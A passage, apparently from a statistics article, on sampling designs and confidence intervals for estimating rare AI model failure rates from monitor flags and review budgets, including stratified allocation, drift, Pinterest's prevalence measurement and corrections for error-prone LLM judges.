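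The alternative is to estimate the failure rates from past reviews, weighting the reviews if the earlier sample was uneven. At low scores, those reviews may contain no failures. Liu points out that if a group's estimated rate is zero, the rule never samples that group again, so later reviews can't correct the estimate if it is wrong. A regression across all scores avoids the zeros by extrapolating from higher scores, but the pattern may not hold at low ones.

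A defensive mixture protects against such mistakes by reserving a share λ of the sampling for purely random selection:

b(s) = λa(s) + (1 − λ)b̂(s),

where b̂(s) is the allocation that the estimated rates suggest. No weight can then exceed 1/λ times its value in a simple random sample. For rare failures, the variance is also at most about 1/λ times that of random sampling, however bad the scores are. Liu recommends a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, citing work by Tim Hesterberg from 1995. The robust sampling method of Li and colleagues uses the same kind of mixture.

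Suppose earlier reviews found no unflagged failures, so the developer wrongly plans to spend the whole budget on flagged conversations.

| Share of random selection (λ) | Error if the estimated rates are right | Error if the unflagged rate is wrongly set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | Estimate stuck near 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% |

Even λ = 0.5 barely reduces precision when the rates are right, because the best split already assigns most reviews to unflagged conversations. The protection would reduce precision more with a better monitor, whose best split differs more from random sampling.

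Failure rates also drift. Liu notes that people who upload forbidden videos may learn which ones the classifier misses, and suggests using only recent reviews or giving older reviews less weight. A new version of a language model could likewise fail in ways the monitor wasn't built to catch. If the monitor's sensitivity fell from 70 to 50 percent while the developer kept the old split, the estimate would still be right on average, but its relative standard error would rise from 44 to 55 percent. Recalculating the split would reverse almost none of this increase, because it comes from the extra failures the monitor misses.

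### Pinterest's daily samples

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy, and a language model labels the sampled items. The chance of drawing item j is proportional to

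wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε),

where Cⱼ is the item's number of views and sⱼ its risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. In production, both exponents are 1.

Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Finding more violations doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. If the scores were true probabilities, γ = 0.5 would be the square-root rule, and γ = 1 would be proportional sampling, which finds many more failures without improving the estimate. Real scores are seldom true probabilities, so γ = 1 may work well, but Dobi and colleagues don't compare the interval widths of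 the two schemes in production.

They do compare them in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5 percent are violations, and 10,000 labels:

- Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46 percent, as the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5 to 1.9 percent.
- Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15 percent.
- At γ = 4, violations made up 20 percent of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

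The reversal at γ = 4 comes largely from the choice of estimator. The simulation divides the estimated number of violating views by an estimate of total views from the same sample. With extreme tilting, low-scoring items rarely enter the sample, and each one that does has a very large weight, so the estimate of total views varies widely from sample to sample. Platforms usually know their total views, and if the simulation divided by that known total instead, its settings imply that the interval at γ = 4 would be roughly half as wide as at γ = 1.

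That result wouldn't make extreme tilting safe, because the simulated scores separate violations from ordinary items unusually well. The average ordinary item scores 0.2, and fewer than 1 in 5,000 violations score below that. In the running example, by contrast, 30 percent of failures score below the monitor's threshold, and any of them that entered a heavily tilted sample would have an enormous weight.

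Dobi and colleagues recommend trying γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days, then using the smallest γ that finds enough violations while keeping the effective sample size above a target. They calculate the effective sample size with Leslie Kish's formula, (Σ weights)²/Σ(weights²), which reflects only how unequal the weights are. The formula can help detect extreme weights, but it leaves out the precision gained by placing reviews where failures are likely. In the running example, it gives the best split an effective sample size of about 1,780, although the split is as precise as about 5,100 random reviews.

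The formula also missed the effect of drift. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the interval widened by 27 percent in a moderate case and 63 percent in a severe one, while Kish's figure stayed roughly flat. The estimates remained correct on average, but the interval widened because the sample contained fewer violations. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in the sample. When its engineers update the risk model, they run the measurement with both the old and new scores and check that the two estimates agree.

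### Combining strata with scores

Stratified importance sampling combines strata with individual scores. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) describe a version developed at Amazon in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size. Within a stratum, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its score raised to a power, and weights correct for the unequal chances. They avoid Neyman allocation because estimating the variance in each stratum would itself take many labels.

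Fixing the number of reviews per stratum removes one source of chance variation, but it also prevents the method from sending extra reviews to strata with many failures. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats score-based sampling alone only when the first effect outweighs the second. They tested it on six datasets by hiding known labels and measuring how many times smaller the squared error was than with random sampling:

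| Dataset (error rate) | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary (0.44%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary (0.44%) | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (0.99%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer (2.46%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default (18.88%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The breast cancer result is the best argument for combining scores with strata, because scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling and the strata made up for it. On a smaller set of handwritten digits, however, the combination reduced the error by a factor of only 2.20 with 80 labels, compared with 3.44 for scores alone. The proprietary dataset most closely resembles rare model failures, but its results for "scores only" and "both" differ by less than two standard errors at either budget. The exponent applied to the scores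 also varied from 0.25 to 1 between experiments, and a developer without labels would have to guess which value to use.

This method needs strata based on something other than suspicion, such as the product or the model version, because proportional allocation between flagged and unflagged conversations gains almost nothing.

An earlier comparison shows why Marsigli and Lopez de Haro were cautious about Neyman allocation. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested sampling schemes on an image classifier across many tasks. They grouped the images into ten strata using predictions of where the classifier would be right. Proportional allocation was always at least as precise as random sampling, with gains of up to about tenfold. Neyman allocation was sometimes worse than random sampling. On one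 task, it assigned too few labels to images with confident predictions, even though the classifier's accuracy on those images varied considerably. It became reliable only when the researchers used predictions from a stronger model and calibrated them against real outcomes. They recommended proportional allocation as the default, which suits common errors but not rare ones.

### Pilot samples and adaptive allocation

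Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the developer is trying to measure. A common solution is to review a small pilot sample first and use its results to allocate the rest of the review budget. In medical research, Han, Lumley and colleagues (2020) split the records they check by hand into a pilot and a second sample whose allocation depends on the pilot (*Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures*).

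When failures are rare, the pilot may mislead the developer. If the developer reads ten conversations from each stratum, the ten unflagged ones will almost certainly contain no failure. The estimated standard deviation for the unflagged stratum is then zero, and a developer who takes that estimate literally will review no more unflagged conversations. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves, for experiments with two groups, that the worst-case loss from trusting a pilot in this way has no upper limit.

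Choi and colleagues avoid zeros by adding half a failure and half a non-failure to each pilot count. This works for common errors, but when errors are rare, the added half failure outweighs the data. Ten unflagged reviews without a failure would give an estimated rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent, which is 150 times the true rate. If the flagged pilot contained one failure, the second stage would include only about 32 flagged reviews, and the relative standard error would be about 60 percent.

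Morikawa and colleagues instead keep a range of plausible variances for each stratum. Before each review, their method draws one value at random from each range and picks the stratum where a review would help most if those values were true. A stratum with few reviews has a wide range, so the method still picks it sometimes. In a test on five simulated strata with error rates from 2 to 35 percent, the method's squared error stayed within about 15 percent of the ideal allocation's. Treating the sample variances as exact gave squared errors up to 38 times the ideal with a two-stage pilot, and up to 79 times when the allocation was updated after each review.

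They found the same pattern with a classifier of online comments. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the fifth of comments where the classifier was least confident. Their method gave that group 695, while the rule that used the sample variances directly gave it 1,506. None of these strata had an error rate below about 2 percent, so the tests don't show how the method would perform on a stratum with one failure in 3,300 conversations. For such a stratum, the range of plausible variances would depend mostly on the developer's initial assumptions.

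No pilot within the budget could estimate the number of missed failures, because reviewers would need to read 3,300 unflagged conversations to expect one failure. But a rough guess is enough. If the developer assumed 100 missed failures instead of the true 300, the rule would assign 408 reviews to flagged conversations. If the developer assumed 900, it would assign 157. In both cases the relative standard error would be 45 percent, one percentage point above the minimum. Results from an earlier model would often be good enough to make this guess. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) also recommends using prior information, because a badly chosen first wave uses too many reviews on uninformative strata.

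Adaptive allocation is more useful when measurements continue for months and labels accumulate. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) shows that a two-stage design beats uniform sampling if the groups differ in variance and the pilot is large enough. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) describes software for designs with several waves.

The estimator has to account for the adaptation, since a pilot that happens to contain failures attracts more reviews to its stratum. Choi and colleagues count the m pilot conversations in a stratum as known and use only the second-stage reviews to estimate the rest:

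rate = (pilot failures + (N − m) × second-stage failure rate) / N,

where N is the size of the stratum. Whatever the pilot finds, the second stage is still a random sample of the remaining conversations, so the estimate is right on average.

### One sample for several kinds of failure

A developer usually wants to measure many kinds of failure, each with its own monitor and its own ideal allocation. Liu left this problem for a later article. The reasoning behind Neyman allocation extends to it, however, if the developer minimises the sum of the squared relative errors. Each stratum's share of the reviews is then proportional to

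Nₕ × √(Σ Sₕₖ²/Fₖ²),

where the sum runs over the kinds of failure, Sₕₖ is the standard deviation for kind k in stratum h, and Fₖ is the total number of failures of that kind.

Suppose the developer's log also contains 200 failures of a second kind, and another monitor flags a different 10,000 conversations that include 140 of those failures. The formula assigns 103 reviews to conversations flagged by the first monitor, 234 to those flagged by the second and 1,663 to the rest.

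| Use of the budget | Error for the first kind | Error for the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| One shared sample of 2,000 | 49% | 101% |
| Two separate samples of 1,000 | 63% | 140% |
| Two separate samples of 2,000 | 44% | 99% |

The shared sample is nearly as precise as two separate samples that together use twice the review budget. Most of the budget goes to conversations that neither monitor flagged, and those reviews give information about both kinds of failure. The saving is smaller if checking for two kinds of failure takes much longer than checking for one. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) addresses the corresponding problem for medical studies that estimate several quantities from one sample.

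Pinterest uses one daily sample to estimate the prevalence of a violation in each country, content age range and part of the site. The system stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each segment, so analysts can calculate a new breakdown without drawing another sample. A small segment may still contain too few violations for a useful estimate. Morikawa and colleagues warn that an allocation designed for the overall average can neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend setting a minimum number of reviews for each group in advance.

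## Confidence intervals when reviewers find few failures

Even with the best split of the 2,000 reviews, the weighted estimate is right on average but usually far off in any single sample. Reviewers read 258 flagged and 1,742 unflagged conversations. Each flagged failure they find stands for about 39 failures in the log, and each unflagged one for about 568. They can expect to find 18 flagged failures, which contribute about 700 to the estimate. The rest depends on a very small count:

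| Unflagged failures found | Chance | Estimated failures in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 700 |
| 1 | 31% | 1,270 |
| 2 | 8% | 1,830 |
| 3 or more | 2% | 2,400 or more |

A typical sample gives an estimate of either 700 or 1,270 failures when the true number is 1,000. The usual confidence interval is too narrow to allow for this error.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the failures in the sample. If reviewers find no unflagged failures, the estimated standard deviation in that stratum is zero, and the formula treats 990,000 conversations as known to be clean. With 18 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, the interval runs from 390 to 1,005, which barely includes the true number. With 17 flagged failures, it would end at about 960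 and miss the true number. Over all possible samples, this supposed 95 percent interval contains the true number only about 73 percent of the time, and nearly all its misses are too low.

Liu found the same pattern in simulations for YouTube. In a small example with 1,000 reviews, the estimated standard error was on average 40 percent too small when the sample from the low-risk group contained no violations. In a larger simulation with five strata, built to resemble YouTube's videos, the normal interval performed poorly until the sample size reached about 100,000. Oversampling suspicious videos makes this worse, because it leaves fewer reviews for the groups where violations are scarce.

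### Intervals for a single stratum

Statisticians have several better intervals for a simple random sample, and each stratum is one. Suppose reviewers find X failures among n conversations.

The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share X/n lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Because this standard error is calculated from p instead of X/n, the interval's width doesn't shrink to zero when X is zero.

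The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior is equivalent to half a failure and half a non-failure, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of a beta distribution with parameters X + ½ and n − X + ½.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of finding X or fewer failures is 2.5 percent, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of finding X or more is 2.5 percent.

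For the 1,742 unflagged reviews, these methods give the following 95 percent intervals for the number of failures among all unflagged conversations. The true number is 300.

| Failures found | Normal | Wilson | Jeffreys | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 2,180 | 0 to 1,430 | 0 to 2,090 |
| 1 | 0 to 1,680 | 100 to 3,210 | 60 to 2,650 | 10 to 3,160 |
| 2 | 0 to 2,710 | 310 to 4,140 | 240 to 3,640 | 140 to 4,100 |

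A developer who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5 percent chance of error on that side, as the rule of three does. If reviewers find no unflagged failures, the upper limit is then about 1,700 unflagged failures. The developer could report an estimated 700 failures among the flagged conversations and up to 1,700 more among the unflagged ones, which is more informative than reporting 700 alone.

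*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares such intervals for very small probabilities. Of the intervals in this table, only the exact one is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, and it is somewhat wider as a result. The Wilson interval usually comes close to 95 percent but can fall short. In the table, when reviewers find two failures, its lower end is just above the true value of 300, so it misses that value in the 10 percent of samples with two or more failures.

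Bai and Lam also point out that a common rule of thumb, to trust the normal interval once the sample contains about 30 failures, is circular. The observed count is itself uncertain, so using it to judge whether the sample is large enough relies on the same normal approximation that the rule is meant to check.

### Combining the strata

The developer needs an interval for the whole log, which is harder to calculate. A weighted count of failures has the same structure as an age-adjusted death rate, in which each age group's deaths get a different weight. According to *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, no exact interval is known for such rates, although one is known for each age group. Several approximations are available.

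A cautious approach is to calculate an exact interval in each stratum and add the limits, but the developer must divide the permitted error between the strata. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) does this for the two arms of an experiment, with a 97.5 percent interval for each. The chance that either interval misses its true value is at most 5 percent, so the combined interval is valid. It is usually too wide, because both strata would rarely be at their upper limits at once.

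The stratified Wilson interval, which Yan and Su proposed in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, allows for this. It replaces 1.96 with a smaller number,

z* = 1.96 × √(Σ Wₕ²vₕ) / Σ Wₕ√vₕ,

where Wₕ is the stratum's share of the log and vₕ is the estimated variance of its failure rate. The developer calculates a Wilson interval in each stratum with z* and adds the limits, weighted by Wₕ. If reviewers find one unflagged failure, z* is 1.59. If they find none, that stratum's vₕ is zero and z* stays at 1.96.

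*Closed-form fiducial confidence intervals for some functions of independent binomial parameters* (Krishnamoorthy, Lee and Zhang, 2014) describes a method that needs only percentiles of beta distributions like those behind the Jeffreys interval. The developer measures the distance from the mean of each stratum's distribution to its limit, then combines the distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

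The Fay–Feuer interval comes from mortality statistics and uses a gamma distribution. Its upper limit is calculated as if reviewers had found one more failure with the largest possible weight, which here is 568. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods* reports that the interval had at least its nominal coverage in every setting tested, but was often too wide.

Here are all five intervals for a sample with 18 flagged failures. The last column is the approximate share of all possible samples in which the interval would contain the true value of 1,000.

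| Method | No unflagged failures found | One found | Contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 390 to 1,005 | 110 to 2,420 | 73% |
| Beta percentiles | 600 to 2,190 | 730 to 3,400 | 95% |
| Stratified Wilson | 450 to 3,250 | 620 to 3,430 | 97% |
| Fay–Feuer | 410 to 2,660 | 380 to 3,760 | Over 99% |
| Exact limits, added | 390 to 3,630 | 390 to 4,760 | Over 99% |

The beta-percentile method looks best here, but one example isn't enough to choose a method. Liu chose the stratified Wilson interval for YouTube because it was slightly conservative and its misses were split fairly evenly between too high and too low once the sample reached about 25,000. Jeffreys intervals contained the truth too rarely in small samples, and their misses tended to be too high. In the running example, half an imaginary failure among the unflagged conversations adds 284 failures to the estimate, which may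 explain this. *Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compared methods for stratified surveys and found that combining rescaled exact-type intervals for each stratum gave the best coverage.

Software can give misleading results without warning. *R/prop_ci.R*, which calculates the stratified Wilson interval in the R package cicalc, uses weights that minimise the interval's width unless the user supplies others. Those weights don't represent any real population, so the developer must enter each stratum's share of the log. The code also reports the unweighted share of failures as its estimate, which in the example is 0.9 percent, well above the correctly weighted interval of 0.045 to 0.325 percent.

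Too many strata can make exact limits too loose to be useful. Suppose the developer splits the unflagged conversations into two groups, samples both at the same rate and finds no failures in either. Separate 97.5 percent limits add up to about 4,200 hidden failures, compared with 1,700 for one limit on the combined group. For this reason, *SemReuse* (2026), a method for reusing stored results in database queries, pools the groups it plans to discard. It also divides the permitted error before sampling, so nobody can choose the division that gives the most flattering result.

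### Why the bootstrap doesn't solve the problem

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the reviewed conversations and recalculating the estimate each time. It needs no formula for the standard error and can handle complicated estimators. Dobi and colleagues use it at Pinterest because a few items with very large weights can make the usual formula unreliable.

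But resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. If the 1,742 unflagged reviews contain no failures, neither will any resample, and the bootstrap interval will be about as narrow as the normal one. If they contain exactly one failure, the result depends almost entirely on that one conversation, which about 37 percent of resamples will omit and the rest will include one or more times.

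Standard survey software has a similar limitation. The R documentation for *svyciprop* warns that all its intervals contain the true value too rarely when the proportion is close to zero, and that none works when the observed proportion is exactly zero. Reviewers found 18 flagged failures, so the developer's overall proportion isn't zero, and the empty stratum can go unnoticed unless someone checks the counts in each stratum.

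### Effective sample size and the count of failures

Survey statisticians often adapt a simple interval to weighted data by replacing the number of reviews with the effective sample size,

n(eff) = p̂(1 − p̂) / estimated variance of p̂,

and the number of failures with p̂ × n(eff). *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* proposed such a modification of the exact interval for surveys with few positive cases.

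The adaptation works only if the estimated variance is about right. In the running example, the true effective sample size is about 5,100. If reviewers find one unflagged failure, the estimated size is about 3,600. If they find none, it is about 28,500, so the samples that miss the hidden failures look by far the most precise. With 28,500, the Wilson interval is 450 to 1,080, hardly better than the normal interval.

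Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, identify uncertainty about the effective sample size as the main reason otherwise good intervals fail in complex surveys. They got better results by estimating the variance with a simple model of the population. The developer could similarly use the effective sample size expected from an earlier model's failure rates. With an effective size of 5,100, the Wilson interval for a sample without unflagged failures is 260 to 1,890. This interval depends on the earlier rates, but it allows for hidden failures.

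Kish's formula can't reveal an empty stratum either, because it uses only the weights. Dobi and colleagues describe the number of violations in the sample as the binding quantity for rare policies.

Even the number of failures can mislead if their weights differ greatly. The effective number of failures, (Σw)²/Σw² summed over the failures found, is more useful. Eighteen flagged failures and one unflagged failure count as only about 4.6 equally weighted ones, because the unflagged failure supplies 45 percent of the estimate. By the 1/√(number of failures) rule, the relative standard error is about 47 percent. With no unflagged failures, the effective number would be 18, so a developer also needs to see the counts in each stratum.

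### Many conversations from one source

Failures often come in clusters. One user may repeat a request that the model handles badly, or a company may send thousands of prompts from one template. If reviewers sample whole clusters of c conversations, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect, approximately

1 + (c − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intracluster correlation, which measures how similar conversations in the same cluster are. It is 0 if conversations in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all fail or all succeed. Suppose the developer picks 400 users at random and reviews five conversations from each. If ρ is 0.25, the design effect is 2, and the 2,000 reviews give as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 400.

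Franco and colleagues tested eight kinds of interval across 648 simulated survey designs, with clusters of up to seven people. When the data were clustered and they estimated the variance in the usual way, all eight kinds contained the true proportion too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did best overall, with Jeffreys close behind. These results don't transfer directly to rare failures, because the smallest proportion tested was 5 percent and the researchers excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, the kind that causes the most trouble when failures are rare.

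When there are few clusters, the variance estimate is unreliable. Franco and colleagues describe an adjustment that multiplies the effective sample size by (t₁/t₂)². Here t₁ is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of units, and t₂ is the same percentile with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus the number of strata. With 12 clusters in two strata, this reduces the effective sample size by more than a fifth.

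Clustering doesn't widen the interval for a given log if the developer draws individual conversations at random from each stratum. The usual variance formula is then correct, however the failures are distributed among users. But clustering does add uncertainty when the developer uses the result to predict next month's failures. Suppose one automated script caused 300 of the 700 flagged failures. Reviewers would find about eight failures from the script among their 18, and 700 would be a sound estimate for this log. But if the script's owner turns it off, those 300 failures won't recur.

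For a prediction of this kind, the developer should treat the user or template as the unit of information. In a bootstrap, that means resampling whole users instead of conversations. It also helps to report how many different users the failures came from and how much the estimate changes when the user with the most failures is left out.

### How large a change two weeks can reveal

Many developers want to know whether a failure rate has changed. Dobi and colleagues calculate the minimum detectable change for daily measurements averaged over a week. If each daily estimate has standard error σ and the days are independent, a seven-day average has variance σ²/7, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/7. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the true change must be at least

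(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ, or about 1.5σ.

The smallest detectable relative change is about 0.76 times the half-width of the daily 95 percent confidence interval, divided by the failure rate. If the developer in the running example reviewed 2,000 conversations from a similar log every day, each day's estimate would have a relative standard error of 44 percent. The smallest detectable relative change would then be about 66 percent, so even 28,000 reviews over two weeks wouldn't reliably show that a fix had halved the failure rate.

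Pinterest can detect much smaller changes:

| Policy area | Labels per day | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The area with the fewest labels has the best sensitivity because the areas differ in prevalence and in the quality of their risk scores. By the formula above, area C's daily estimate has a relative standard error of about 3.3 percent, as it would with roughly 900 equally weighted violations in 10,000 labels. Its sample evidently contains far more positives than reviewers would find when model failures are rare.

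The formula is a best case because the days are rarely independent. If ρₗ is the correlation between estimates l days apart, the variance of a weekly average grows by a factor of

1 + 2 Σ (1 − l/7)ρₗ, summed over l from 1 to 6.

If the correlation is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, the variance of a weekly average is about 2.4 times what it would be if the days were independent. For two weeks far enough apart to be independent of each other, this would raise a minimum detectable change of 5 percent to about 7.8 percent. Dobi and colleagues therefore check their figures against past fluctuations. They report that in many policy areas, changes in the mix of topics and inconsistent labelling cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. More labels would do little to reduce the variation from those two sources.

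Pinterest alerts an engineer when a weekly shift exceeds the minimum detectable change. This is stricter than the formula's threshold for significance, which is 1.96 standard errors. The stricter test produces fewer false alarms, but a true change exactly equal to the minimum would trigger the alert only about half the time, since the measured shift is as likely to fall below the true change as above it.

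### Planning the sample size

The first step is to choose a margin of error relative to the failure rate, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends. An absolute margin can make the sample far too small. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent and a margin of one percentage point, the standard formula gives a sample of only 38 reviews, which would probably contain no failures.

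Next, the developer guesses the number of failures in each stratum, using an earlier model's results if possible. Let F be the guessed total and r the target relative standard error. With the best split between strata, the required number of reviews is approximately

n = (Σ NₕSₕ)² / (F²r²),

where Nₕ is the size of a stratum and Sₕ its standard deviation. For the running example, a relative standard error of 25 percent takes about 6,300 reviews and one of 10 percent takes about 39,000.

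The third step is to calculate how many failures reviewers can expect to find in each stratum. With 6,300 reviews, about 5,450 would go to unflagged conversations, and reviewers would still have a 19 percent chance of finding no failures there. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires reviewing about 9,900 unflagged conversations, and finding ten failures on average requires reviewing 33,000. The developer should repeat these calculations with a more pessimistic guess, such as 900 hidden failures instead of 300.

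To detect changes, the developer can choose the smallest change it wants to detect and calculate the sample size it needs, as Dobi and colleagues do. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, detecting a 25 percent change between two weeks requires an effective sample size of about 36,000 a day. Under the best split, each review is as informative as about 2.6 random ones, so the developer would need about 14,000 reviews a day, which is more than most teams could do with human reviewers.

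Before spending the budget, the developer should simulate the whole procedure. A short program can create thousands of artificial samples from the guessed failure rates, calculate an interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the assumed true rate. This would have shown the normal interval's 73 percent coverage before anyone read a conversation.

Reviewers can instead continue until they have found a fixed number of failures, which Bai and Lam call targeted stopping. This sets the approximate relative precision in advance, but not the number of reviews. Finding ten unflagged failures would take 33,000 reviews on average and possibly many more. The interval must also account for the stopping rule, and Bai and Lam give an exact version that does.

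If the developer can't increase the budget, it can combine samples from several periods. Six monthly samples like the one in the example would contain 10,452 unflagged reviews and about three unflagged failures. If reviewers found none, the upper limit would drop from 1,700 hidden failures a month to about 280. That limit would apply to the six-month average, so it could hide a recent rise.

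## Correcting for judges and reviewers who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that every reviewed conversation is labelled correctly. In practice, a judge does most of the labelling, and it misses some real failures and reports others that aren't there. A larger sample doesn't reduce the resulting error in the estimated failure rate.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Let p be the prevalence of failures, r the judge's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The judge labels a share r of the failures and a share f of the ordinary conversations as failures, so the rate it measures is

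m = rp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Suppose a judge with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 percent labels all one million conversations in the running example. It finds 900 of the 1,000 failures and wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 ordinary conversations. The measured rate m is 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true rate. Putting m, r and f into the formula gives the true rate of 0.1 percent.

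The correction works reasonably well when the outcome is common. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes a language model that labelled 56.4 percent of about 4,000 job-matching records positive. People checked about 100 records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5 percent and a false positive rate of 22.2 percent. The corrected figure was 66.6 percent, with an interval of 47.9 to 85.3 percent, which was good enough to choose between two investments.

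### Why false positives dominate

The relative error of the uncorrected rate is

(m − p)/p = f/p − (1 − r + f).

Poor sensitivity can lower the measured failure rate by at most 100 percent, but the false positive term f/p has no such limit because it grows as failures become rarer. If the true failure rate p and the false positive rate f are both 0.1 percent and the sensitivity r is 0.9, the measured rate is about 90 percent too high. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the judge would miss many more failures, but the measured rate would be more accurate, at about 50 percent too high, because the missed failures would offset more of the false positives.

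False positives also make improvements look smaller. If a fix halves the true prevalence to 0.05 percent, this judge's measured rate falls by only 24 percent, from 0.19 to 0.145 percent.

When failures are very rare, even a tiny false positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. OpenAI's judge labelled 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as unsafe help on self-harm. If it wrongly labelled one ordinary reply in 54,000, half of the replies it flagged would be false alarms.

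Human reviewers can cause the same problem, and unequal weights can increase a mistake's effect on the estimate. Under the best split of the 2,000 reviews, each failure reported in an unflagged conversation counts as about 568 failures in the log. Reviewers who mislabel one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as a failure would report about 1.7 false failures among the 1,742 unflagged reviews, adding nearly 1,000 failures to the estimate. A second expert should check every failure reported in an unflagged conversation, which takes little time because there are so few. This check can only lower the estimate, since it doesn't look for failures that the first reviewer missed.

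### The limits of the correction

The developer has to estimate r and f from conversations that experts have labelled. Suppose experts check 3,000 ordinary conversations and find that the judge wrongly labelled three of them as failures. The estimate of f is then 0.1 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of about 0.02 to 0.29 percent. With m at 0.19 percent, the corrected prevalence is 0.19 percent at the lower end of that interval and −0.11 percent at the upper end. If the true f is 0.1 percent, experts will find six or more false positives in about 8 percent of such checks, enough to make the corrected prevalence negative.

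Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[Var(m) + p² Var(r) + (1 − p)² Var(f)] / (r − f)².

When failures are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from f. With a hundred labelled failures, uncertainty in r would add only about 3 percent to the relative standard error. Reducing the contribution from f to 10 percent would take about 124,000 labelled ordinary conversations. Experts could reach the same precision without the judge by reading 100,000 random conversations.

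In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when correcting a judge's results works better than using the same number of human labels on a plain random sample. If a judge is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, their formula implies that a 90 percent accurate judge helps only when the true failure rate is between 17 and 83 percent. Even a 99 percent accurate judge needs a true rate above about 1 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the formula's condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

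Published corrections sometimes give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to the share of recommended titles that don't exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores exceeded 100 percent. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 100 percent, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation and the correction's assumptions probably didn't hold. Lee and colleagues' interval cuts off values below 0 or above 1. A developer who does this should also report the uncut estimate, because a prevalence of zero may only mean that the judge's false positive rate, f, was overestimated.

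### Checking the judge's positives and negatives

It is much cheaper to have experts check the judge's verdicts directly. They read a random sample of the conversations the judge called failures, which gives its precision, and a random sample of those it called ordinary, which gives the share of failures it missed. Then

p = m × precision + (1 − m) × share of failures among the judge's negatives.

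In the example, 900 of the judge's 1,899 positives are real failures, a precision of 47 percent. By checking 200 of the positives, experts would be able to estimate the number of real failures among all 1,899 to within about 7 percent. The method is efficient because all the false positives are among the judge's positives and make up more than half of them, whereas experts who read random ordinary conversations find a false positive about once in 1,000.

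This is the two-phase design again, with the judge acting as the monitor. The judge's negatives still contain 100 failures, about one in 10,000. With 2,000 expert labels, Neyman allocation assigns 173 to the positives and 1,827 to the negatives. The next table compares this with other uses of the same labels, assuming that the judge has already labelled the whole log:

| Use of 2,000 expert labels | Relative standard error |
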